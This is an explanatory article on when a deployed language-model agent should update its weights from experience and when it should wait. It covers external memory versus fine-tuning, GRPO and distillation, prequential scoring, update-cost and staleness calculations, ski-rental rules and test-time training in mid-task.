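# When a deployed language-model agent should update its weights from experience, and when it should wait

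## How an agent can learn after it has been deployed

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of time. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. These usually stay fixed after release, but the agent builds up a record of attempts, results and feedback as it works. Its operator can store that record as text for the model to read on later tasks, or train the model on it, which changes the weights. Training takes time and computing power and can damage the model, so an operator who wants to train has to decide when.

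Most of the research on when an agent should update its weights and when it should wait dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it uses fairly small models, because researchers need access to the weights, and it is often unclear how well the findings apply to the largest models.

### Two places to keep a lesson

A coding agent might fix reported bugs every day in a single repository, which holds one project's source files and their history. If it spends half an hour on a failing test before finding that the project's tests run properly only with a certain setting switched on, that lesson should help it the next day.

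The agent can write down what it has learned. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, then puts the note into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it acts. But context lasts only as long as the task, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) does not count a fixed model with temporary context as a continual learner. To last from one task to the next, the note must be stored outside the weights, in external memory. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts such memories by how much they have been processed. For a coding agent, the least processed memory would be yesterday's complete command log. A note that a missing setting took up half an hour would be more processed, and a general rule for running the project's tests, drawn from a dozen sessions, would be the most processed of the three.

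The operator can also store the lesson in the model's weights, by training the model on yesterday's session until it switches the setting on without a note. The lesson then takes up no context, but it is much harder to find and delete. That is one reason most deployed agents keep their memories in stores that people can inspect, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026).

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professional work assignments, puts both places into one definition. The learner's state is a pair $(\theta_n, s_n)$, where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights after $n$ learning updates and $s_n$ for what the harness retains outside them, in other words the external memory. New experience $e_n$ changes each part through its own rule:

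$$\theta_{n+1} = U^{\theta}_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n), \qquad s_{n+1} = U^{s}_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

In an agent that only takes notes, the first rule leaves the weights $\theta_n$ unchanged. Both rules take both the weights and the notes as input, so the agent can use stored notes to train its weights, and the notes it writes depend on its current weights.

The definition doesn't require the two rules to run at the same time, and even text can follow more than one schedule. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the weights fixed and turns an informative step into a written lesson, which the agent may use on its next step. The agent can use it in later tasks only after the lesson's predictions have come true in episodes other than the one that produced it.

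### Ways of changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The trainer supplies a text that the model should have produced and adjusts the weights so that each token (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Training lowers $-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $x_i$. For the coding agent, the text might be a question about how to run the tests, followed by the right command. The agent in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) writes question-and-answer pairs of this kind from its own session and trains on them. If the trainer uses yesterday's raw log instead, the half hour of wrong guesses also becomes more probable, because the method trains the model to reproduce everything in the text.

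Reinforcement learning needs no model answer, only a way to score the outcome. In a repository the tests can do that. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, whose experiments include an agent working through the issues of one repository, sample 16 attempts in parallel, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and its advantage is that reward minus the average of the group:

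$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts fix the bug, and the reward is 1 for a fix and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable. A clipping rule limits the step. Once a token in a successful attempt is 1.28 times as probable as it was under the weights that generated it, raising its probability further does not reduce the loss. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the task provides no training signal. The user of a deployed agent wants only one fix, so somebody has to provide a safe copy of the repository for the extra attempts and a grader to mark them.

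Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. The two can be almost the same model. Give the teacher a helpful text, such as yesterday's note about the setting, withhold it from the student, and train the student to produce what the teacher produces. In the version that Mirtaheri and colleagues test, the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's own, and its extra text $h$ is a successful attempt from the same group or, failing that, the feedback on the attempt in question. The student makes an attempt, and training reduces the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities along it:

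$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid c, h)\big),$$

where $c$ is the text that both models read, including the student's attempt so far, $\bar\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. GRPO spreads a single advantage over a whole attempt, while the teacher supplies a target at every token, including for tokens that the student did not choose. Everything depends on the teacher making good use of the extra text. If the note leads it to skip a check, the student learns to skip the check.

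Consolidation means training an agent's weights on experience that was first stored in external memory, and distillation is an obvious tool for it. When consolidation succeeds, the agent can rely on its weights for what it once needed a stored note to do. This result is called internalisation.

All of these methods can leave the original weights fixed and instead train an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Only $B$ and $A$ train, and together they hold 262,144 numbers, under 2% of the original. The 32 is the adapter's rank, the same rank that Mirtaheri and colleagues use. Removing $BA$ restores the original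 model exactly, so an operator can keep one adapter per repository or discard one that has gone wrong. But discarding an adapter trained on a month of tasks removes everything it learned, both good and bad. Since training changes the adapter and the model computes with it, an adapter belongs to $\theta$ in the definition above, and training one is a weight update.

Replay mixes stored older material into training on new material to help the agent keep the abilities it already has. Without it, a week of training on database fixes may leave the coding agent worse at date handling, which it used to do well. Such a loss is called interference, or forgetting when the agent had itself learned the ability earlier. Researchers had found the effect in neural networks by 1989. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* cites work on language models in which replay preserved earlier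 abilities and removing it caused severe forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which deals with continued training on large bodies of text, bases the amount of replay on how far the model's prediction loss on older material has risen above the original model's. A rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean worse performance on actual tasks, so the paper tests that separately.

Replay also gives the operator a reason to keep records that the agent no longer reads. Once the lesson about the test setting is in the weights, the note can be removed from the context, but the session it came from may still be useful in a later round of training. *ENGRAM* (2026) therefore treats when to train on a record and when it may be deleted as separate decisions.

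### Scoring an agent that is still learning

An ordinary test measures a fixed model. An agent that learns on the job changes between tasks, so evaluators must specify which version of the agent a score describes. Prequential evaluation settles this by scoring the agent on each task before letting it learn from that task. The name goes back to a 1984 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) defends the approach for models that keep changing as data arrive.

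Mirtaheri and colleagues apply it to 22 issues from xarray, a Python library, and to three other sets of related tasks. They shuffle each set into a stream. On task $j$, the agent makes its 16 attempts with the same weights and retained context, and $p_j$ is the share that succeed. The agent updates only after these attempts, and it makes further training attempts at the task that do not count toward the score. The score for a stream of $N$ tasks is $S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j p_j$, so it counts only attempts at tasks the agent had not yet seen. Because the score from a single ordering is noisy, they run five orderings.

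Looser scoring tends to overstate how much an agent has learned, most plainly when tasks repeat. An agent that fixed a software issue yesterday can reuse its patch if it gets the same issue today, but that patch won't help with a different one. *SEA-Eval* (2026) reports that its best agent became 68% more efficient between the first and third runs of identical tasks. That figure combines gains from better ways of working with gains from remembering the answer, though the benchmark measures transfer to other tasks separately. Zhao and colleagues give each task five times and average over all five attempts, but they also report first attempts separately. *LifeMem* (2026) trains on a sequence of tasks and then tests on all of them, which is a fair test of retention but doesn't adequately measure whether the training helps with new work.

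Selection can also create the illusion of learning. In *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent must pass each of five levels to unlock the next. With one submission allowed per level, the median pass rate among the remaining agents rises from 50% at the second level to 75% at the fifth. Some of the rise may be learning, but the tasks an agent struggled with have dropped out by the later levels.

A system may also score high only because its model is strong. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every system with and without its accumulated state, and calls the difference in reward the gain. It then divides the average gain by the room for improvement. If a system earns 0.6 without its state and 0.7 with it, out of a maximum of 1, it has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. *PAST-Bench* (2026) also uses matched runs, but counts the difference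 as learning only where it exceeds the effect of shortcuts and surface memorisation measured on control tasks.

Prequential scoring is useful for deciding when to update because it automatically reflects the effect of delay. If the operator trains only on Fridays, the agent is scored on Wednesday's tasks with the previous Friday's weights. The score does not include the cost of computing or damage to abilities that the tasks in the stream never require.

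### The timing question

Now count tasks instead of updates. After task $j$ the agent has weights $\theta_j$, external memory $s_j$ and a store of experience $e_j$ on which it has not yet trained. Some number of tasks remains before the operator replaces the agent or its job changes, and this number is the horizon. The operator sets $d_j = 1$ to train now or $d_j = 0$ to wait:

$$\theta_{j+1} = \begin{cases} U^{\theta}(\theta_j, s_j, e_j) & \text{if } d_j = 1,\\ \theta_j & \text{if } d_j = 0.\end{cases}$$

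The timing question is which rule for choosing $d_j$ gives the best total performance over the horizon, after subtracting the costs of updating. The rule can use only what the operator knows after task $j$. Whichever rule the operator uses, the external memory may change after every task.

When to update is a separate question from what to learn and how to train. What to learn is a matter of selecting which experience goes into $e_j$. For example, if the agent found a workaround while the package server was down, $e_j$ could include or omit that transient experience, which is useless once the server is back. How to train is the choice of $U^\theta$, such as fine-tuning, GRPO or distillation, with or without replay. Even with the data and method fixed, one must still decide whether to run the job tonight or next week.

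In practice the questions affect each other. Waiting a week makes it easier to see that the outage was an accident. But the method can limit how long the wait can be, as it does at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, on real user interactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a short cycle keeps the data on-policy, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. Older data would make training harder.

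The possible moments run from the middle of a task to never.

- Within a task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, train an adapter every five steps on text from the episode in progress, then reset it, so that nothing carries over to the next task.
- After each task. Mirtaheri and colleagues come close to this with GRPO: they update after each of two rounds of attempts at a task, and the adapter persists through the stream.
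- After a batch. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from user interactions, turn them into reward signals, adjust all the weights, check the new model for regressions and release it, as often as every five hours. The check is an acceptance test, which a new model must pass before it replaces the old one. For its code-completion model, Tab, Cursor reports 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next step.
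- On a trigger, a rule that starts an update when some measured quantity crosses a threshold. In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* the quantity is the length of the context, and training begins when the context budget is full. A falling success rate could serve as well.
- Never. *Memento-Skills* (2026) puts all learning into an external library of skills, and describes fixed weights as the normal condition of deployed agents, because continual training is costly and complex.

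These moments can overlap, since a full context can trigger an update halfway through a task. A person doesn't have to choose among them. *Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes agents that update by predefined rules from agents that decide when and how to learn as they work.

There are four views on when an agent should update its weights. The first is that it should train immediately and often, because until it does, it works without improvements it could already have had. The second is that it should leave its weights alone and rely on external memory, which takes effect immediately and which people can read and correct. The third is that it should gather experience in external memory and consolidate it into the weights in rounds, once there is enough to tell lasting patterns from accidents. The fourth is that it should follow no fixed schedule and update only when a measured signal indicates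 that the update will be worthwhile.

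## What an update costs, what waiting costs, and how they add up

Training the agent now incurs the full training cost immediately, while the benefit comes one task at a time. If the operator waits, they spend nothing on training, but the agent keeps failing tasks that an updated model would have solved. To choose, the operator has to add up the training costs and the losses from failed tasks over the horizon. The calculation is short, but its inputs are hard to find, and much of the theory comes from work on small classifiers and old rent-or-buy problems.

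### What an operator pays for an update

Collecting experience may cost more than training on it. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) spent $322.81 training a model with 7 billion parameters to do machine-learning engineering, which meant editing a training script, running it and trying to raise its score. About two thirds of the money, $214.47, went on collecting 10,000 example runs from an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Supervised fine-tuning cost $79.20 and reinforcement learning $29.14. A deployed agent gathers experience anyway, though not the extra attempts that GRPO needs. Because a complete run can take hours, Liu and colleagues kept the cost of reinforcement learning down by having the model practise single steps taken from the stored runs.

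Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, also count the staff who deploy and maintain a model, the work of collecting and cleaning data, and the higher risk of any new deployment. They expect the total cost to be high for large language models and wherever a new model needs extensive validation. Both conditions apply to a language-model agent. If its acceptance test has 200 held-out tasks, checking each update takes about as much work as 200 ordinary tasks, however little the update changed.

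An update may also make the agent worse at something else, and later sections cover how often that happens. The expected harm to include in the total is the chance of damage times the loss per task times the number of tasks before somebody repairs it. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten lowers the success rate by 10 points and the operator notices after 50 tasks. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 50, or half a lost success per update. If nobody notices for 1,000 tasks, it rises to 10 lost successes. An operator can remove a trained adapter as soon as the damage shows, so the time to notice matters more than the time to repair.

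A single update can also take much less computation. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. After being trained once, the hypernetwork takes in the model's internal activations from each session and produces an adapter in a single pass, with no further training. Most of the computation moves into that initial training, but the operator still has to test each adapter and accept some risk of harm.

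### What an operator pays for waiting

The main cost of waiting is the staleness cost, the performance lost by keeping the current weights when an updated model would do better. This is different from a fall in the success rate. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a firm that predicts house prices. If studio apartment prices have changed but customers ask only about mansions, a new model will hardly improve the answers they get. They also describe a case in which the questions become harder while the facts stay the same. Errors rise, but retraining would produce the same model, so the staleness cost is zero.

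Their measure handles both cases. Let $M_{t'}$ be the present model, trained on the data $D_{t'}$ of an earlier period, and let $Q_t$ and $D_t$ be the questions and data of the current one. The function $\Psi$ adds up the model's errors on a set of data, giving more weight to errors on examples that resemble the questions. The staleness cost is

$$\overline{\Psi}_{t,t'} = \Psi(Q_t, D_t, M_{t'}) - \Psi(Q_t, D_{t'}, M_{t'}).$$

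The second term removes the errors that the model would have made on today's questions even if the world had not changed. So a week of unusually hard bugs is not a reason to train a coding agent, unless the training would have helped with those bugs.

Waiting can also make prompts longer, since the agent has to keep its experience as text. *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026) measured the cost in conversations of up to 400 turns. By the end, sending the full transcript every time cost up to 12.7 times as much as using a memory system that had broken even. One system, Hindsight, never broke even in some settings, and with short messages it cost up to 3.3 times as much as sending the transcript. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), with a context of about 100,000 tokens, a memory system cost more on the first turn ($0.045 against $0.027), about the same by the tenth, and about 26% less by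 the twentieth.

So an operator can often avoid most of the cost of long prompts without any training. The operator should therefore count only what a weight update saves compared with a good external memory, since almost any update would look worthwhile compared with keeping the full transcript in the prompt.

A memory that uses few resources may still lose information, and that loss should be counted too. Many coding assistants summarise their context when it fills up, then summarise the summary. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tested this on ten long software sessions. After three rounds, the assistant retained 36.8% of what it had known, compared with 80.4% after consolidation into the weights. However, repeated summarising is a weak alternative to training, and a store that keeps the original records wouldn't lose them in this way.

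The remaining drawback of not training is that the agent repeats exploration, such as looking up on Tuesday what it found out on Monday. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that keeping past experience in the context already reduces this repetition, but the agent may then skip checks that the new task needs. When they added GRPO, the agent still made fewer lookups, and it inspected and verified more of the current task. An agent that keeps its experience in the context but doesn't train therefore loses only the extra inspection and verification.

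### Counting both in successful tasks

To compare these costs, an operator needs a common unit, and successful tasks are a convenient one. If a success is worth $20 and an update costs $180 in total, the update's cost equals the value of 9 successes. Saving 20 cents per task on prompts is worth 0.01 successes per task, the same as raising the success rate by one percentage point.

The exchange rate between training time and errors is a judgement. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis leave it to the system's administrator, who might decide that one second of training is worth 30 wrong answers. Regol and colleagues use the ratio $\alpha = c/(eN)$, where $c$ is the cost of retraining, $e$ the cost of an error and $N$ the number of predictions in a period. At $\alpha = 0.9$, retraining costs as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong. For a model that predicts whether electricity prices will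 rise or fall, they worked out the best retraining schedule over eight periods in hindsight. It contained no retraining when $\alpha$ was 0.9 and an average of 5.6 retrainings when $\alpha$ was 0.1. The data were the same, so two operators who value errors differently can rightly disagree about when to train.

Once everything is in one unit, the basic rule is to update if

$$gH > c + h,$$

where $g$ is the gain in success rate per task, $H$ is the horizon, $c$ is the cost of the update and $h$ is the expected harm. With a gain of 3 points, a cost of 9 successes and an expected harm of 1, the agent needs at least 334 more tasks to justify the update. With a gain of 10 points it needs just over 100.

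The horizon is measured in tasks rather than days, so the same update may cost very little per task for Cursor, which has many users, and far too much for an agent that serves one team. The horizon can also end before the job does. An adapter trained for one base model generally won't fit the next, so if the operator plans to switch models in a month, only that month's tasks count.

Regol and colleagues derive a related limit that can rule out training altogether. Let $L$ be the most by which the error rate in any period could change if the model had been trained one period later. Over $T$ periods, the best number of updates is at most

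$$T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}.$$

If this limit is below 1, the operator should never retrain. The limit is safe but loose. On one of the paper's synthetic datasets, it ruled out retraining only when $\alpha$ exceeded 0.96, although the best schedule in hindsight included no retraining from about $\alpha = 0.5$.

### Now, later or both

An operator can use the basic rule to judge whether an update is better than no update, but not whether the same update would be better next month, when there is more experience to train on.

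In an invented example, an update now would add 3 percentage points to the success rate, and an update after 100 more tasks, with more data, would add 6. If the operator can make only one update, then over a horizon of $H$ tasks, updating now brings $0.03H$ extra successes and waiting brings $0.06(H - 100)$. The cost of the update is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison. The two options are equal at $H = 200$, with 6 extra successes each. If the horizon is shorter, the operator should update now. If it is longer, it's better to wait, because the larger gain has more tasks in which to make up for the late start.

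If the operator can make both updates, the horizon no longer affects whether the early one is worthwhile. Suppose the later update brings the agent to 6 points whether or not there was an earlier one. The early update then helps only on the 100 tasks in between, where it adds 3 successes. It is worth making only if its drawbacks amount to less than 3 successes, even if the agent will work on another million tasks.

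The best plan for any given update cost comes from combining that cost with the cost of waiting. These figures come from the invented example, and the cost includes expected harm.

| Cost of one update | Best plan, by number of tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| 2 successes | Up to 66: no update. From 67 to 166: now only. From 167: both. |
| 4 successes | Up to 133: no update. From 134 to 199: now only. Above 200: later only. |
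| 9 successes | Up to 249: no update. Above 250: later only. |

If an update means giving up more than 6 successes, updating now is never the best plan, because any horizon long enough to make up for that loss is also long enough to make waiting better. Updating early therefore makes sense only when the loss is small, even before considering whether frequent training is harmful.

More generally, let $g(t)$ be the gain from a single update made after $t$ more tasks. Its total benefit is $g(t)(H - t)$. Waiting a little longer raises the gain by $g'(t)$ on each of the $H - t$ tasks that remain, but gives up $g(t)$ on the task that passes in the meantime. The operator should therefore wait as long as

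$$\frac{g'(t)}{g(t)} > \frac{1}{H - t}.$$

If the gain from an update starts at zero and grows in proportion to experience, the best time to update is halfway through the horizon. If it grows with the square root of experience, so that each task adds less to the gain than the one before, the best time is a third of the way through.

Whether to update or wait depends on the shape of $g(t)$, and the evidence on that shape is mixed. Liu and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning with 3, 6 and 9 training tasks. On ten unseen tasks, the model improved the starting scripts by an average of about 3%, 6% and 16%, respectively. The last three training tasks added more than the first six, which is a strong argument for waiting. But two of the ten test tasks, cleaning up scanned documents and identifying whales, account for almost four fifths of the final average, so the steep rise may not be typical.

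Training on large bodies of text usually brings diminishing returns. Regol and colleagues cite a scaling law in which the prediction loss is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.095, so each doubling of the data lowers the loss by only about 6%. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* reports that ordinary gradient training on an agent's history overfits the early sessions, and that performance falls as the history grows. An operator therefore can't assume that waiting longer will produce a better update.

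### The best fixed interval

Many operators would rather have a schedule than a calculation for every update. The simplest version assumes that an update makes the model fully current and that the staleness cost then grows by $s$ with every task. After $n$ tasks the agent is losing $sn$ per task, so its average loss over the interval is $sn/2$. If an update costs $c$, spreading that over the interval adds $c/n$ per task. The operator wants to minimise

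$$\frac{sn}{2} + \frac{c}{n}.$$

Setting the derivative $s/2 - c/n^2$ to zero gives

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{s}}.$$

If each update reduces successes by 9 and the loss from staleness grows by 0.005 per task, the best interval between updates is $\sqrt{3600}$, or 60 tasks. At that interval, staleness and updating each reduce successes by an average of 0.15 per task. If the loss from each update were four times as large, the agent should update half as often.

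The formula works well even with rough estimates. Updating every 30 or every 120 tasks, which is half or twice the best interval, loses 0.375 successes per task instead of 0.30, or 25% more. Misestimating the update cost by a factor of two adds only about 6% to the loss, because the formula takes the square root of that cost, which shrinks the error. Regol and colleagues found something similar with a more elaborate method. On the dataset where they tested it, the exchange rate $\alpha$ had to be far off before total cost rose by more than 1%.

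The assumptions are a bigger problem than the estimates, because staleness rarely grows at a constant rate. A coding agent may work for months in a stable repository without getting any worse, then fall behind in one afternoon when the team changes its build system. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared a fixed retraining interval, tuned on past data, with a rule that retrains when estimated staleness crosses a threshold. On a synthetic data stream that changed in regular cycles, the fixed interval's total cost was 16% above that of the best possible schedule, and the threshold rule's was 18% above. They then kept the same stream but drew all the questions from one unchanging region, so that many of the changes no longer mattered. The fixed interval's total cost was then 105% above the best schedule's, while the threshold rule's was 16% above. Their models were small classifiers, but a fixed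 interval also ignores changes in an agent's workload.

The formula also treats every update as equally good, however little experience went into it. As $c$ falls towards zero, the interval it gives shrinks to a single task, which can't be right if one task is too little to learn from. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) provides some evidence on this from a team of agents that periodically turns records of past tasks into written procedures, without training any weights. Doing so every 5 tasks worked better than every 2, 10 or 20. The paper's interpretation is that at 2 tasks the agents wrote procedures before they had enough evidence, and that at 10 or 20 useful experience sat unused for too long. So there can be a best interval even when $c$ is negligible, but testing four intervals in one text-memory system can't establish what it is for weight updates.

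An update also doesn't always make the model fully current, and it can cost more after a long interval than after a short one, because a month of logs takes longer to clean and train on than a day's. If the cost were proportional to the amount of data, the $c/n$ term would be constant and the operator would have no reason to wait. Waiting saves money because some costs, such as those of the acceptance test and the release, are the same however much data has accumulated.

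### How many runs repay the training

Liu and colleagues provide one of the few worked sums for an actual agent. They divide the one-time cost by the saving per run:

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{pre}}}{\Delta c}.$$

Here $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the $322.81 spent before the model was deployed, and $\Delta c$ is the difference in cost per run between their small trained model, which costs under a cent, and an agent that prompts a much larger one. The training pays for itself after 1,518 to 4,262 runs, depending on the competitor. Breaking even at 1,518 runs implies savings of about 21 cents per run, and at 4,262 runs about 8 cents.

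An agent that does 20 such runs a day would need between 76 and 213 days to recover the money. That is a long time to leave a model unchanged, and the competing models in the comparison, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already have successors at different prices. If the saving per run halves, the number of runs needed to break even doubles.

The calculation compares a cheap trained model with expensive untrained ones, so the saving comes from using a smaller model rather than from solving more tasks. It also leaves out differences in quality. Across all 13 test tasks, the trained model improved the starting scripts by 16.4% on average, while three agents built on GPT-5 improved them by 18% to 21%. An operator who cares about that difference would have to subtract its value from the saving, and might then need many more runs to break even, or never break even.

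*TRACER* (2026) does a similar calculation for a system that uses reinforcement learning to decide how much of each tool's output to keep in an agent's context. Training cost $2,800, and the trained system saves about 39,000 input tokens per session, worth 11.7 cents. It therefore takes about 24,000 sessions to recover the training cost, which is about 24 days at 1,000 sessions a day but more than three years at 20 a day. The paper notes that this calculation excludes, among other things, server costs, retries, maintenance, changes in the workload and the value of any change in task success.

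Organising experience as text breaks even much sooner. *User as Code* (2026) converts a user's records into a program that the agent can query, and finds that this breaks even after 3 to 11 questions compared with putting all the records into the context each time. The systems do different jobs, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But the gap between about ten uses and several thousand explains why an operator who expects few uses, or is unsure how many to expect, would start with external memory.

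### When nobody knows the horizon

All of these sums depend on $H$, which operators often don't know, because a customer may cancel or a better model may come out next week. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s as the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis by the day or buy them, but doesn't know how long the season will last. The rule is to rent until the total rent paid equals the purchase price, and then buy.

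Suppose skis cost $200 to buy and $20 a day to rent, and a skier rents for 10 days, then buys on the eleventh if the season is still going. If the season ends before then, renting was the cheapest option. Otherwise the skier pays $400 in total, while someone who knew the future would have bought on the first day for $200. This rule never costs more than about twice the best possible cost in hindsight, which *Optimal Algorithms for Ski Rental with Soft Machine-Learned Predictions* (2019) gives as the smaller of the total rent and the purchase price.

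Buying earlier or later makes the worst case worse. A skier who buys after 5 days of renting has spent $300, and if the season ends on the sixth day, renting throughout would have cost $120. A skier who rents for 20 days before buying has spent $600, when buying at the start would have cost $200. Choosing the day at random, with suitable probabilities, lowers the expected cost to $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58, times the best possible cost. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) notes that no rule can improve on either figure without further information.

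For an agent, the staleness cost is the rent and the update is the purchase. The operator adds up the successes lost since the last update and trains when the total reaches the cost of training. With the numbers used for the fixed interval, the total after $n$ tasks is $sn^2/2$, which reaches 9 when $n = 60$. The square-root formula gives the same interval because, when staleness grows steadily, the total staleness cost over the best interval equals the cost of training. The ski-rental rule therefore reproduces the best schedule in that case, and it can also adapt when staleness grows unevenly.

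This rule's worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure good results in ordinary cases. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested a similar method, which keeps a running total of estimated staleness, retrains when the total crosses a threshold, and then resets it to zero. They tuned the threshold on past data instead of setting it equal to the cost of retraining. On two of their three real datasets, the method came within about two percentage points of a simpler rule that uses only current staleness. On the third, electricity prices, it was 40% above the best possible cost, against 8% for the simpler rule.

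The guarantee also depends on several conditions, most of which fit weight updates poorly. Buying skis ends the rent for good, while an update usually removes only some of the agent's failures. This doesn't affect the guarantee as long as the operator counts only the failures that training would remove. But updates also go stale. The Bahncard problem, named after a German railway discount card, is a closer match, because the traveller buys a card that discounts each ticket for a limited time. *The Primal-Dual method for Learning Augmented Algorithms* (2020) treats ski rental as the special case in which the card makes travel free and never expires.

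The factor of two still holds with repeated updates if an older model is never better than a newer one. Between any two consecutive updates under the rule, the operator loses $c$ through staleness and the update costs another $c$, for a total of $2c$. Over the same period, an operator who knew the future would either have trained, at a cost of at least $c$, or kept a model at least as old and lost at least $c$ through staleness. This condition is demanding for language models, because a newer model may have learned from a server outage or forgotten how to handle dates, in which case the older one may well be better and the argument fails.

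Unlike a skier, who gets a bill every day, an agent's operator also has to estimate the running total, because the operator can see which tasks failed but not which of them an updated model would have solved. The agent's next update may also improve while the operator waits, unlike the skis in the shop, and the ski-rental rule puts no value on that improvement. The rule may therefore lead the operator to train too early when the gain is still growing fast. If training on the experience on hand would not improve the agent, the staleness cost is zero, and an operator who measured it correctly would never train.

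## The case for updating at once and often

Every rule in the previous section depends on estimates of the horizon, the harm from running outdated weights, and how much better a later update would be. An operator can avoid most of this guesswork by training so often, and with so few resources each time, that the exact timing hardly matters. An update that takes almost no resources is worth making even when a better one will follow soon.

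Experience also tends to be most useful on the next few tasks. A team that fixes payment bugs this week may turn to its search page next week. Suppose a lesson loses 5% of its value with every task that passes. If the operator trains the agent once every 20 tasks, lessons wait up to 19 tasks and keep, on average, about 64% of the value they would have had with immediate training. This assumes that the agent learns a lesson equally well alone or in a batch of 20, and much of the disagreement over timing is about whether it does.

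Limited context is another reason to train soon. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) argues that context is temporary and scarce, while a deployed agent needs lasting improvements. External memory partly addresses this by retrieving only the notes that matter for a task, but it helps less when a single task produces a very long record. Wang and colleagues observe that agents on long tasks search the same places again, repeat failed actions and drop approaches that were working. The evidence may still be in the context, but the model no longer uses it reliably.

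### Training in the middle of a task

Wang and colleagues propose agentic test-time training (aTTT), which trains an adapter while the agent is still working. After every fifth step, the system takes a piece of text from the episode and trains the adapter on it with two small adjustments, using ordinary next-token prediction. It then loads the updated adapter and the agent continues. The training makes the chosen text more probable and uses no grader or reward.

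Wang and colleagues try three sources for that text. "Self" is the agent's latest message, including its reasoning and action. "Env" is the environment's latest reply, such as a list of what is on a table. "Summary" is a short progress note on the whole episode so far, and writing it takes one extra call to the model.

Training on the agent's own messages can reinforce its mistakes. In one test episode, the agent had to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. Without training, it picked up the first bar, failed to pick up the second, put the first one back, and kept picking up soap and putting it down until it ran out of steps. If an agent stuck in such a loop trains on its latest message, it becomes more likely to repeat the useless actions and then train on them again. Failed episodes showed an early and lasting rise in repeated text. When the system trained on such episodes without a safeguard,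 the adapted model moved far from the original, with a KL divergence above 2.

The safeguard in aTTT is to count repeated text for less. For each token in the new training text, the system looks at every three-token sequence that contains it and finds how often each one occurred in earlier training texts from the same episode. If $f$ is the highest of those counts, the token's weight in the loss is

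$$w = \max\left(w_{\min}, \frac{1}{1+f}\right),$$

with $w_{\min}$ set at 0.05. Treat each word as one token, and suppose that earlier training texts contained "take soap from counter" three times. The new text is "take soap from drawer". The sequence "take soap from" has occurred three times, so its three words each get a weight of 1/4. The word "drawer" belongs only to "soap from drawer", which is new, so it keeps a weight of 1. The adapter therefore learns mostly from the part that has changed.

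Repetition still has some effect. A phrase that appears once in each of ten updates gets weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 2.9 instead of 10. But the weighting kept the KL divergence on failed episodes below 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested aTTT on ALFWorld, a set of 140 household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands, with a limit of 50 steps per task. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, completed 50.7% of the tasks without training. With aTTT, it completed 55.7% when it trained on its own messages, 55.5% with the environment's replies and 54.3% with summaries. When it trained without the safeguard, it completed between 51.0% and 53.1%. These figures are averages of three runs, with standard errors of about one to two points, so the safeguard's benefit is uncertain in any single comparison. However, aTTT beat training without the safeguard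 in all nine combinations of model and text source.

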